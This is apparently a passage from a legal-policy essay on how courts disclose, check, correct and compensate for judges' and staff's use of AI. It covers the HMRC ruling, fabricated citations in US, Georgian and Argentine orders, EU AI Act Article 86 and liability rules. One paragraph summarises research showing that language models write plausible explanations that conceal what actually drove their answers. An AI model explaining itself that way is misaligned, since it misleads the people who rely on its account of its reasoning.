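In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) used AI for a narrower task. The case involved eleven appeals over about £15 million in tax on gains from offshore trusts. The taxpayers wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over more documents, and McNall decided this request in August 2025 on written submissions, without a hearing. According to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*, the decision appears to be the first of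 its kind published in the UK.

No rule required McNall to explain his use of AI, but he wrote that he had used it mainly to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries as a first draft and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He said he had not used it for legal research. He named Copilot Chat as the tool that the judiciary's guidance provided for. He said the task was suitable because the parties' positions were entirely in writing, he had heard no evidence, and he didn't have to decide whether anyone was honest.

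McNall relied on a test from the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from his tribunal, to show that the decision was his. Under that test, a fair reading of the decision must show that the judge has "brought their own independent judgment to bear". His reasons about the documents are better evidence of this than his assurance. For example, he pointed out that the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, and he doubted that HMRC could have lost its copies of its own letters. He ordered a further search but refused access to HMRC's internal papers, because officials' private views of the tax scheme were unlikely to settle whether the gains were taxable.

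The parties could check much of this because they had written the submissions that the AI summarised, so either side would have noticed if the decision overlooked an argument. But they couldn't see the summaries, and the word "principally" allows for other uses. This level of disclosure seems enough for a procedural order, but in a case that depended on forty witness statements, the parties would have good reason to want more detail.

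### Which judges have to tell the parties?

McNall's disclosure was voluntary because English judges have no general duty to describe their research or preparatory work. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) does not require them to disclose AI use either, provided that they follow the rest of the guidance. Judges "must always read the underlying documents" and should discuss AI use with their clerks and other staff. The guidance describes AI as useful for summaries but does not recommend it for legal analysis.

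Other systems range from compulsory disclosure to none:

| System | Must the judge disclose AI use? | Related rule |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Yes, including which tool and how | AI may not replace the judge's reasoning |
| Vatican City | Yes, for AI-generated content | Only the judge may interpret the law and assess the evidence |
| California | The judge should consider it for content that goes to the public | No confidential data in public tools |
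| Brazil | No, the judge may choose | The court's system must record the use automatically |
| England and Wales | No general duty | The judge must read the documents |
| New Zealand | No, for chatbots | Staff must discuss their use with the judge |

The entries for Colombia, the Vatican, California and New Zealand draw on the Victorian Law Reform Commission's comparison. The commission also lists Canada among the systems that require disclosure and Illinois among those that don't, but neither fits its category well. Canada's Federal Court promised to consult the public before it uses AI in making judgments, which is different from telling the parties in a case that it has used AI. The Illinois rule concerns pleadings, which the parties write.

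New South Wales largely avoids the question of disclosure by barring judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence for a judgment or even proofread a draft. This rule is easy to state, but it denies judges some harmless help, and a judge who breaks it has a strong incentive to hide it.

Brazil's Resolution 615 lets judges choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped to draft it, but requires the court's internal system to record the fact (Articles 19(6) and 33(3)). Article 33 also requires courts to tell the public, in plain language, about AI in the services they provide and to stress that the AI's proposals aren't binding. A litigant can therefore know that a court has a drafting tool but not whether the judge used it in their case. These articles don't give litigants access to the internal record.

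UNESCO's draft guidelines, in the version the Victorian commission quotes, would have judges put AI-generated text in quotation marks and cite the tool. This would work for the answers the Colombian judge pasted. It is less useful for an AI-generated summary, because a judge may write every word of the decision and still rely on what the summary included.

### Arguments for and against disclosure

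The New York City Bar Association, whose report the Victorian commission cites, argues that disclosure makes judges accountable for their use of AI, lets parties object to improper use and helps appeal courts. The Colombian court adds that parties can't effectively challenge material they don't know about. A litigant can't answer an AI summary that the judge never mentions, as they could an expert's report or a textbook that the judge cites.

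Judges have a serious argument against having to disclose AI use. Representatives of Victoria's Supreme Court told the commission that a court's reasons "stand on their own" and that an appeal can correct any errors in them. Judges don't list every book they opened or every conversation with a clerk, and the law protects the confidentiality of that work. On this view, the quality of a judgment doesn't depend on who drafted it, and judges needn't disclose that they used software to produce a sound one.

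The homeowner's case partly supports this reply. If the judgment ignores the photographs, the homeowner will notice even without knowing that a tool left them out. But an appeal may depend on whether the judge overlooked the photographs or considered them unimportant. In *Volpi v Volpi* (2022), the English Court of Appeal held that an appeal court must assume the trial judge considered all the evidence, mentioned or not, unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. That assumption is reasonable if the judge has read the file, but less safe if the judge worked from an AI summary. English judges have a duty to read the documents, but this supports the assumption only if they comply with it. A homeowner who doesn't know about the summary can't tell the appeal court about it.

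Disclosure also has drawbacks. It can encourage a losing party to appeal over the software instead of the decision, and it exposes judges who disclose to criticism that their colleagues avoid by staying silent. McNall's routine order about documents made the legal news because of eight paragraphs near the end about his use of AI. A compulsory rule would spread this burden more fairly, but judges might then add the same sentence to every judgment, as websites do with cookie notices. Brazil's resolution seems to reflect a similar concern about public trust, since it calls for informing court users about AI without damaging the credibility of decisions.

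As a compromise, the commission recommends that courts publish a list of the AI tools available to judges, who would not have to disclose supportive uses in individual cases. This works for spelling, formatting and ordinary searches, but it is too weak for summaries of evidence, which the commission also counts as supportive, because a summary can change what a judge knows about a case.

A better test is whether the output could have affected the findings, the law or the result. If so, the judge should state in two or three sentences which tool was used, for what task, and how the output was checked. The prompts can stay confidential. If an AI summary covers a large file, the court could send it to both sides before judgment and give them a week to point out omissions. The homeowner would spot the missing photographs within minutes, while the court could still consider them. This would delay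 some cases. Some litigants would also reargue the whole dispute in their corrections, so the court should accept only those that identify missing or misdescribed documents.

Judges also need to know when their own staff have used AI, for example to write a memo, because otherwise they can't give the parties an accurate account of its use. New South Wales judges should require staff to tell them about any use of generative AI for research. Victoria's Supreme Court considered such a rule unnecessary because judges and their associates already talk openly, but the commission still recommends encouraging these conversations.

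### How far does Article 86 reach?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

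A court judgment can meet these conditions, because the list includes court systems. A defendant whose judge relied on a high-risk system to refuse bail would have a strong claim. The homeowner's claim is weaker, since a judge might say that the summary was background rather than the basis of the decision. The right does not apply to systems outside the high-risk class, and Manos and colleagues note that the Act excludes purely ancillary tasks, such as anonymising judgments, from that class. Other EU or national law can restrict the right, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

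Even when it applies, Article 86 adds less than its name suggests, because a properly reasoned judgment already gives the main elements of the decision. The article adds an explanation of the system's role, which falls mostly under the second duty and slightly under the third. A court could explain that a tool ranked the documents and the judge read the first fifty, without explaining why the model ranked them in that order.

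EU data protection law may sometimes require more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The case concerned a fully automated decision by a business, so it doesn't settle what courts owe litigants. But a similar procedure would have let a Wisconsin judge examine the COMPAS formula in private.

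Article 86 also leaves it unclear who should answer a request for an explanation. The deployer is usually the court, so the request might go to an administrator, who should not add to or reinterpret a judge's reasons after judgment. The judge can avoid this by describing the tool's role in the judgment, using a standard description that the technical team keeps up to date. The same description could be used in the notices that Article 26 requires. Courts have some time to prepare these descriptions, since the main rules for high-risk court systems don't apply until December 2027.

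### When a model drafts the reasons

All these rules assume that the reasons are the judge's own. A language model can write convincing reasons for almost any result. It can support a judgment for the builder on the ground that minor defects don't excuse payment, or one for the homeowner on the ground that a roof has to keep out the rain. Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, has said that a model trained on the law reports could probably produce something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment.

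An AI model's explanation can mislead readers because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that rarely mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but a judge still can't tell from a well-written explanation whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

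Second, the text may not describe the judge's thinking. A judge may favour the builder because he seemed honest in the witness box, while the model's draft relies on a clause in the contract. If the judge signs the draft, the homeowner will appeal against the point about the contract and never learn what decided the case. The judge also loses the chance to test their reasoning by writing it out. Having to explain in their own words why the photographs don't matter may show them that the photographs do, whereas they may accept a smooth paragraph on the same point without question.

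Defenders of AI-drafted judgments usually reply that judges have long signed drafts by their clerks. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), the English Court of Appeal upheld a judgment in which about 94% of the words came from the winning side's written submissions. The court strongly criticised the judge for copying but was satisfied that he had considered the issues himself. They argue that if a judge can adopt the words of a clerk or even a party's lawyer, a judge should also be able to adopt a model's.

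This is right about authorship, because the homeowner needs the stated reasons to be the real ones, whoever worded them. The Canadian Judicial Council treats help from law clerks and computer programs alike, forbidding judges to delegate their decisions to either.

Comparing a model to a law clerk works less well when the judge has to check the draft. A judge who wonders why a draft omits photographs in evidence can ask the clerk, who may remember thinking them too blurred to help. A model asked the same question will produce another plausible text. A clerk's bad habit also affects only one or a few judges, while a fault in a shared model can affect everyone who uses it. And a clerk normally drafts after the judge has said who should win and why, whereas a model can draft before the judge has formed a view.

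The last difference is the easiest to remove. Before asking for a draft, the judge could write a short note of the result, the decisive facts and the answer to the losing party's best argument. This might take five minutes in the roof case. A judge who can't write the note isn't ready to ask for a draft. Once the draft is done, the judge can compare it with the note and delete any reason that played no part in the decision. The judges in the Shenzhen study worked in roughly this order.

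Using AI to edit a judgment is safer than using it to draft one, but the edits still need checking. Gageler stressed that the tool the High Court planned to test for editing judgments would improve a text, not write the original. The Victorian Law Reform Commission warns that even a rewrite for clarity can change the legal meaning. "The builder should have sealed the joint" might become "the builder failed to seal the joint", which turns a duty into a finding that he broke it.

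### Two ways to write the same judgment

Suppose that the homeowner in the roof case has produced photographs and a quotation for the repair, and that the summary tool left out the photographs. The first invented passage is defective:

> I have carefully considered all the evidence and submissions. The claimant completed the work under the contract. The defendant has raised concerns about its quality, but these do not outweigh the obligation to pay. AI was used in preparing this judgment, in accordance with the applicable guidance. The defendant must pay £4,000.

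The homeowner can't tell from this whether the judge thought that the roof didn't leak, that the leak was someone else's fault or that it made no legal difference. The sentence about AI leaves out which tool was used, for what task and by whom. The same paragraph would fit almost any dispute about building work.

The second passage is adequate:

> The builder says that the water came from an old gutter, which he had not agreed to replace. I do not accept this. The photographs show the ceiling wet directly below the new roof joint, two metres from the gutter, and he agreed that he had sealed that joint. He did not challenge the quotation of £1,500 for the repair. I therefore deduct that sum from the £4,000 and award him £2,500. I used the court's summary tool to list the documents. It omitted the photographs, which I found when I read the file, and I have reported the omission. I did not use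 AI to make these findings or write these reasons. The court's website describes the tool and gives its error rates.

The judge gives the reasons and discloses the AI use, and the technical team provides the explanation on the website. The builder now knows that an appeal must address where the damp patch is, and the homeowner knows that the £1,500 came from the quotation.

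## Correction, discipline and compensation after an error

Suppose the judge in the roof case never finds the photographs and orders the homeowner to pay £4,000 instead of £2,500. The homeowner can ask the judge for a correction, appeal, complain about the judge, or try to recover the extra £1,500 from somebody. Courts have now dealt with enough AI errors to show how well these routes work. In those cases, the other side's lawyers or an appeal court usually found the mistake after the court's own checks had failed.

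### Errors from the judge's staff

Two US federal judges issued orders containing false material within three weeks of each other in 2025. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors who accused CorMedix of misleading them. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors that the company's lawyers had reported in the opinion. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted passages that did not appear in the cited cases and misstated the outcomes of some of them.

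Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the judiciary's Administrative Office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had then published an early draft by mistake. The draft had not gone through the usual reviews, which include citation-checking software. He had banned generative AI for research and drafting, but had told his staff only orally. He withdrew the opinion after the lawyers wrote to him on 22 July. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that his corrected opinion in late August again refused to dismiss the case.

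On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law and named parties and four other people who were not in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to draw together public information about the case, and that an early draft had gone out without the normal review. Both sides noticed the errors, the Magnolia Tribune reports, and the judge replaced the order on 23 July.

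These letters explain how false material got into the drafts, but not who published them or whether either judge had read them first. If a court can issue an order that its judge has not approved, a stricter AI policy will not solve the problem. Neals has since put his ban in writing and strengthened his reviews. Wingate has a second clerk check every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach printed copies of the cited cases. The printouts should expose an invented precedent, but not the references to people who were not in the Mississippi case, which a reader could have caught only by checking the case file.

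### Errors from a lawyer's draft

In many US courts, a lawyer drafts a proposed order for the judge to sign. This saves the judge time, but an AI error in the lawyer's draft can end up in the court's order.

The Georgia Court of Appeals decided one such case in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). A husband had obtained a divorce after notifying his wife only through a published notice. The wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The judge refused, in an order that cited two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, appeared to have prepared the order.

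The wife pointed this out on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not respond, and 11 of the 15 case citations in her brief were invented or irrelevant. One was cited to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The appeal court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose.

Georgia's appeal courts presume that a trial judge followed the law, so the wife's failure to supply a transcript of the original hearing would normally have defeated much of her appeal. The invented cases rebutted that presumption. Watkins did not decide whether the wife should win, because the appeal court could not properly review an order based on fictitious law. The court also made no finding about who had put the cases into the order, since it corrects legal errors and does not settle disputed facts, so nobody established why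 the trial judge signed it.

In a Georgia murder case, the prosecutor drafted an order denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life plus 13 years. The judge adopted much of the draft, including AI-generated citations to cases that did not exist. Georgia's Supreme Court sanctioned the prosecutor and urged trial judges to keep AI's faults in mind when reviewing proposed orders, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026). In California, an appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing invented cases in a dispute about a dog. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the commissioner who approved the order in that dispute had since become a judge.

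A Georgia trial judge has tried to stop such errors before they reach an order. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) applies a certification rule to briefs and proposed orders from lawyers and from people who represent themselves. Certification makes it easier to punish a careless lawyer, but it could also make a busy judge too trusting. The court should still look up every case in an order before signing it, which would have taken a few minutes for the two cases in the Georgia divorce.

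### The Esquel conviction

A judge in Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, used AI himself. In June 2025 he convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The defence had challenged the two main pieces of evidence, which were security camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant, his clothes and his car. Just above the passage of his ruling that rejected these challenges, the judge had left a chatbot's message describing a re-edited point IV as "ready to copy and paste".

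The appeal judges noticed the stray line while checking how the trial judge had answered the defence. They annulled the conviction on their own initiative in October 2025 and ordered a new trial. In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), Judge Carina Estefanía wrote that the trial judge had not disclosed his use of AI, so nobody could know what he had asked or trace his reasoning. The stray line showed that he had not checked the text properly. The passage also named people involved in the trial, which suggested that he had given confidential data to the chatbot. She thought he had probably delegated the decision on the evidence.

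The line is good evidence of careless proofreading but weaker evidence that the judge delegated the decision. A "re-edited" passage usually has an earlier version, so the judge may have written his own ruling and asked the chatbot to tidy it. He could also have asked the chatbot to decide the point and then requested a shorter answer. The judgment does not show which happened.

Two prosecutors challenged the annulment, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia de Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that a judgment may be annulled only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. It found neither, and sent the case to a new panel of appeal judges, who must decide the defence's original complaints about the evidence and the sentence.

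The Superior Tribunal de Justicia de Chubut had itself issued the rules that the trial judge appeared to have broken, the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025). It confirmed that the rules bind judges, but held that a breach is a failure of professional duty and does not in itself invalidate a judgment. An appeal court should examine the reasons a judge gives. How the judge arrived at them is secret, and a judge who had to account for every source could lose the freedom to think independently.

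### Correction by the same judge

The judge who made the mistake can usually correct it fastest. Judge Wingate, for example, replaced his order within three days. An appeal can take months and costs money.

However, judges have limited power to correct their own decisions. In England, the "slip rule" covers accidental slips and omissions, such as a wrong date or an arithmetic error. Judges can also reconsider a decision before the court seals the order. Once the court has sealed the order in the roof case, the judge cannot use the slip rule to change £4,000 to £2,500 because of overlooked photographs. That would be a new decision on the evidence, so the homeowner would normally need to appeal.

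Wingate called his mistakes "clerical". He later explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. That distinction is reasonable for a misspelt name, but an order that relies on people who are not in the case needs more than a clerical correction. The parties should have a chance to argue whether the result still follows without the false material.

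The corrected CorMedix opinion reached the same result as the first. The errors may have made no difference, or the judge may have found it hard to reconsider a publicly announced result. A tool's recommendation can anchor a judge in the same way. For a procedural ruling, the time saved probably justifies leaving the correction to the same judge. If the error affected a finding about guilt or a witness's honesty, a second judge should review it.

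Both federal judges removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would rely on them. The senator asked them to restore the originals for transparency. In Mississippi, the Magnolia Tribune says Judge Wingate backdated the new order, while Wingate says the docket entries showed the replacement. Courts could avoid this dispute by leaving the original order available with "withdrawn" across every page. People could then see what went wrong without mistaking the order for law.

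### When should AI use alone undo a judgment?

A rule that annulled every judgment written with AI would be unworkable where courts use AI routinely. In the administrative courts of Río Negro, the province north of Chubut, judges prepared 3,461 of 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026). The rule would have annulled almost four in five rulings, including many that no party had reason to complain about.

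Some uses do no harm. In a South African case about a repossessed car, the judge asked ChatGPT to match the customer's payments with the bank's ledger, disclosed this and checked the result. Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, also quotes another South African judge, Ingrid Opperman, who holds that "responsibility for accuracy in all respects rests with the author". The customer in the car case could check the payments against his own records and appeal over any that was missing, without challenging the use of ChatGPT.

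An Argentine appeal court in Morón applied similar reasoning to a lawyer who had left fragments of his exchange with an AI system in a criminal appeal. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the court held that using AI was not an independent ground for nullity, and that the consequences depended on the strength of the lawyer's arguments and on whether anyone had suffered prejudice. His client therefore did not lose the appeal just because of the lawyer's carelessness.

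There is a serious argument for annulling some judgments even though their result may be correct. Giammalva Bonfigli, in *Copiar y pegar*, compares the Esquel annulment with the Colombian Constitutional Court's ruling on ChatGPT and finds that both courts relied on the principle of the natural judge, which entitles people to a decision from the judge the law assigns to them. If software made the decision, the defendant has lost that right, even if the assigned judge would have agreed. A conviction by a person posing as a judge would be invalid for the same reason, even if it was correct.

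The timing of a draft can reveal this kind of violation. In a Colombian prosecution for sexual offences against a child, the defence found a draft conviction in the digital case file before closing arguments. The draft already contained an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year prison sentence, and it showed signs of AI use. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the country's Supreme Court upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. The draft would have been just as objectionable if a clerk had written it, because it suggested that the court had decided the case before hearing the defence.

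Invented precedents are harder to deal with because the legal rule may be correct even if the cited case does not exist. A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, cited several non-existent rulings in a property dispute. The state's High Court let the order stand because it considered the law in it correct. In February 2026, India's Supreme Court took up the matter and said that a decision based on fake judgments would amount to misconduct, not merely an error in deciding. A judge who cites invented cases should answer for it, but the winning party should not have to fight the dispute again if an appeal court can find real authority for the same rule. The Georgia divorce was different because the order cited only invented cases.

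Chubut's requirement of concrete harm is a sensible starting point, but it is hard to meet when judges do not have to record their use of AI. The Esquel defendant could not prove that a chatbot had decided his objections, because only the judge knew what he had typed into it, and an appeal court could not tell from well-written reasons whether a chatbot had decided them.

A better rule would require the trial court to give the appeal judges its log of the tool's use when there is a concrete sign of trouble, such as a leftover chatbot message, an invented case or a summary that omits important evidence. If the log shows that the judge entered the result before asking for a draft, the judgment would stand unless the reasons are wrong. If there is no log and the affected passage could have changed the result, the appeal court should decide that question again without deferring to the trial judge.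 The appeal court would not need to see the judge's prompts unless the log left a serious doubt about who had decided the case.

Courts can sometimes decide the affected question again without a new trial. In Esquel, the question was whether the court could use the footage and the expert's report. The appeal judges might have settled this themselves and spared the victims of a 2023 robbery a second trial. A new trial makes more sense when the AI-written passage concerns whether a witness told the truth, because appeal judges cannot easily assess that from a transcript.

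### Discipline of judges and staff

An appeal corrects a decision, while discipline deals with the judge's conduct. Most systems keep the two apart so that nobody can punish a judge for an unpopular ruling. US federal law, for instance, allows the chief judge of a circuit to dismiss a misconduct complaint that directly concerns the merits of a decision. A complaint that a judge misunderstood a precedent would fail for this reason, but one that the judge signed an order without reading it should have a better chance because it concerns conduct.

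AI errors have rarely led to public discipline of a judge. Before the two federal judges explained what had happened, law professor Christina Frohock predicted in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* that they were unlikely to face discipline and that nobody could compel them to explain. They answered only after a senator wrote to them. His letters led to the fullest public account of either error, but the CorMedix case was still open at the time. Politicians who question judges about open cases may influence their rulings as well as their use of AI. A judicial body with the power to require and publish a written explanation would be safer.

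Senator Grassley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that judges cannot excuse a faulty order by blaming an intern or a clerk, any more than a lawyer can excuse a faulty brief by blaming a junior colleague. He is right that judges must answer for their orders, but courts treat the two professions differently. The Georgia and California lawyers received penalties in published decisions, while the judicial officers who had approved their orders mostly received warnings or no penalty that became public.

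In Chubut, discipline is the main remedy left after the highest court's ruling, which treats a breach of the AI rules as a failure of professional duty. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the court was examining the Esquel judge's conduct. Separately, the provincial judicial council closed a misconduct complaint against him in November 2026 without sanction. According to Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026), that complaint was about selling online courses, posting on social media and failing to withdraw from a case. Its dismissal therefore does not resolve any question about his use of AI.

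Staff have less protection than judges, because a judge can quickly end an intern's placement, while removing a federal judge requires impeachment by Congress. Both federal judges said they had taken appropriate action against the person who used the AI tool, but neither described that action. The New Jersey intern had also broken the law school's policy, which the school pointed out when it contacted the judge.

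Disciplining a clerk is fair when the clerk hid AI use or ignored a clear rule. It is less fair when the rule existed only orally, as in New Jersey, or when a supervisor expected work too quickly for the clerk to check it. In 2023 Brazil's CNJ opened an inquiry into a federal judge whose judgment had cited precedents invented by ChatGPT. The judge blamed the mistake on a staff member and the pressure of work. An inquiry into a judge can establish whether that explanation is true, but it is not well suited to changing the workload.

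Severe penalties can also discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes. Courts could promise not to dismiss staff who promptly report an honest mistake, while still allowing dismissal for concealing one. Courts would then have a chance to correct an order before the losing side pays a lawyer to find the error.

### Who pays?

A successful appeal in the roof case would repair most of the loss, because the builder would have to return the £1,500. Compensation matters when an appeal comes too late or cannot restore what somebody lost, such as three weeks spent in jail.

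The injured person can rarely recover money from the judge. Judicial immunity protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions so that the threat of being sued does not influence them. The protection is so broad in the US that the Supreme Court applied it in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) to a judge who had approved, without a hearing, a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. A judge who relied on a faulty summary could easily claim the same protection. US courts generally extend it to law clerks who help with decisions.

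Absolute immunity does not cover everything that judges and court staff do. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court refused it to a judge who had dismissed a probation officer, because the dismissal was an administrative act. Choosing software for a whole courthouse looks closer to managing staff than to deciding a case. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Court also refused absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a trial transcript, because reporters do not exercise the kind of discretion that judges do. By the same reasoning, whoever runs a faulty transcription tool could be open to a lawsuit. A claimant would still have to show that this person owed them a duty and caused the loss, and other immunities might apply.

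The state is the more realistic source of money, but countries limit its liability too:

| Country | When the state pays for a court's error |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | For a judge's act in good faith, human rights damages are mainly available for unlawful detention |
| Germany | For a wrong judgment, normally only if the judge's breach of duty was a crime |
| Spain | For judicial error, once a court has formally declared it, and separately for the "abnormal functioning" of the justice system |

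The homeowner would get nothing under the English or German rule, because losing £1,500 involves neither detention nor a crime. Spain's second category looks more promising because it covers failures in how the system runs. A litigant could argue that a court was functioning abnormally if it kept using a summary tool after the tool failed a test. The ministry would probably reply that the judge should have read the file, which would make the claim one about judicial error again. The state can then recover money from a judge only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence.

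These limits exist for good reason, since a generous right to compensation would let the losing party in any case reargue it as a claim against the state. That concern is much weaker when the claim is about a documented software fault, because nobody needs to decide whether the judge weighed the evidence correctly.

### Claims against the developer

A person harmed by an ordinary defective product can often sue its maker without proving negligence. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation that created New Jersey's risk checklist, the PSA, under the state's product liability law. A New Jersey court had released a man before trial, and days later he allegedly murdered her son.

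The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that the PSA was not a product because the foundation did not distribute it commercially, and because it supplied information and recommendations to a judge and so was neither a tangible object nor similar to one. The court added that strict liability for information and ideas would raise free speech concerns. Its opinion does not bind later courts, even within the Third Circuit.

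The first reason would not help a company that sells a drafting tool to courts. The second might, although US judges have begun to distinguish the design of software from the ideas it communicates. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design. A litigant could try to argue that missing photographs were a design fault in the software that reads attachments. But US product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses, and the vendor would argue that the judge's decision, not the summary, caused the harm.

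The EU has settled part of this question through its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including cloud software, as a product. The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover a version that a court was already using by then. Makers remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. National courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

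The directive could therefore apply to a vendor's court tool, but it covers few of the losses that a wrong judgment causes. It compensates individuals for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, exclude purely financial loss and discrimination as independent grounds for a claim. The directive does not cover the homeowner's £1,500. It does not list detention either, though a defendant who developed a medically recognised psychological illness in jail might have a claim if a faulty score had led to the detention. The vendor could not reduce its liability to that defendant simply because a judge had also been careless.

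The directive covers products supplied or put into service as part of a commercial activity, so it probably does not cover a tool that a court builds for itself. It also exempts free open-source software developed outside commercial activity. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. National negligence rules still apply, as does the court's contract with the vendor. Under that contract, the court can be compensated for a defective tool even if a litigant receives nothing.

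### Faults that have no forum

A judge's error at least has somewhere to go, even if discipline is rare. Faults in buying a tool, setting workloads or maintaining software usually do not:

| Fault | Where someone can raise it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A judge signs an order without reading it | Appeal court, disciplinary body | A new decision, perhaps a sanction |
| A lawyer files invented cases | The same court, professional regulator | A fine or an investigation |
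| A clerk hides the use of AI | The judge or court employer | A warning or dismissal |
| Administrators buy a tool that failed its tests | An audit, if one takes place | Advice to do better |
| Case targets leave no time to check outputs | Talks between judges and administrators | A lower target, perhaps |
| Nobody repeats the tests after an update | A contract claim by the court | Money for the court, none for litigants |

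The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate in a letter that its interim guidance holds both the users of AI and the people who approve its use accountable for the work. This principle is useful because it includes administrators. However, the letter does not identify a body to which an injured litigant could complain about an approval. The office also does not systematically track nationally how judges respond to filings that may contain AI errors. It would need national records of errors in judges' own orders to discover that several came from the same product.

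Appeals are a poor way to find such patterns. In the example of the updated summary tool, which omits something important in 90 of every 1,000 files, 12 litigants might notice and appeal. Each of the 12 panels may conclude that one judge overlooked one document. Each could be right about its own case while the tool keeps omitting documents from other files. An appeal court should be able to correct the judgment and also send the suspected fault to the technical team and require an answer. If the team confirms the fault, administrators should tell the parties in the other affected cases while they can still appeal.

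In England, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can investigate poor administration by HMCTS, but not what staff do on a judge's authority. The ombudsman could probably investigate a failure to install a security update, but perhaps not an error in a summary that a clerk generated at the judge's request, even if the same neglected software caused it. Parliament could close this gap by letting the ombudsman examine how the tool was tested and maintained without reviewing the judgment.

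Courts could also run a small compensation scheme for confirmed software faults. The homeowner would need to show that the photographs were in the file, that the tool left them out and that an appeal could no longer repair the loss. A judge who had no part in the original case would estimate whether the photographs would have changed the award. The court could pay a fixed share of the £1,500 and recover it from the vendor if the contract allowed. The main difficulty is that assessing a small claim carefully can cost more than the claim is worth. For losses of this size, a standard payment based on the log and the file would be cheaper and probably fair enough, but a person who spent three weeks in jail should have a full hearing.

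## Whether the judge alone can bear responsibility

Most court rules on AI hold the judge responsible when an output is wrong. An early version of the English guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Judicial Guidance*, makes judges "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". This wording omits others who may have bought the tool, set the judge's workload or updated the model.

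Hardly anyone disputes that the judge should decide the case, but people disagree about who should have to explain a failure and bear its consequences. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a paper on company leadership, draws on a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship in which a person explains their conduct to a forum and the forum evaluates it. On this view, holding one person accountable doesn't make another less accountable. A judge can answer to an appeal court for a judgment while an administrator answers to an auditor for the workload.

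### The case for the judge alone

If only the judge is responsible, the parties know exactly who decided. The Justice Speakers Institute worries that responsibility for a biased output will spread between the judge, the vendor and the data scientist who designed the model. It points out that vendors and developers are outside the ethical codes and disciplinary bodies that bind judges. If the judge answers for everything, a homeowner who loses the roof case can appeal one judgment to one court without having to find out which of several people caused the mistake.

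The rule also protects judicial independence, because anyone who has to answer for a judgment will want some say in it. If administrators had to defend the results of cases, they would have good reason to review draft judgments, as leaders of some Chinese courts already do.

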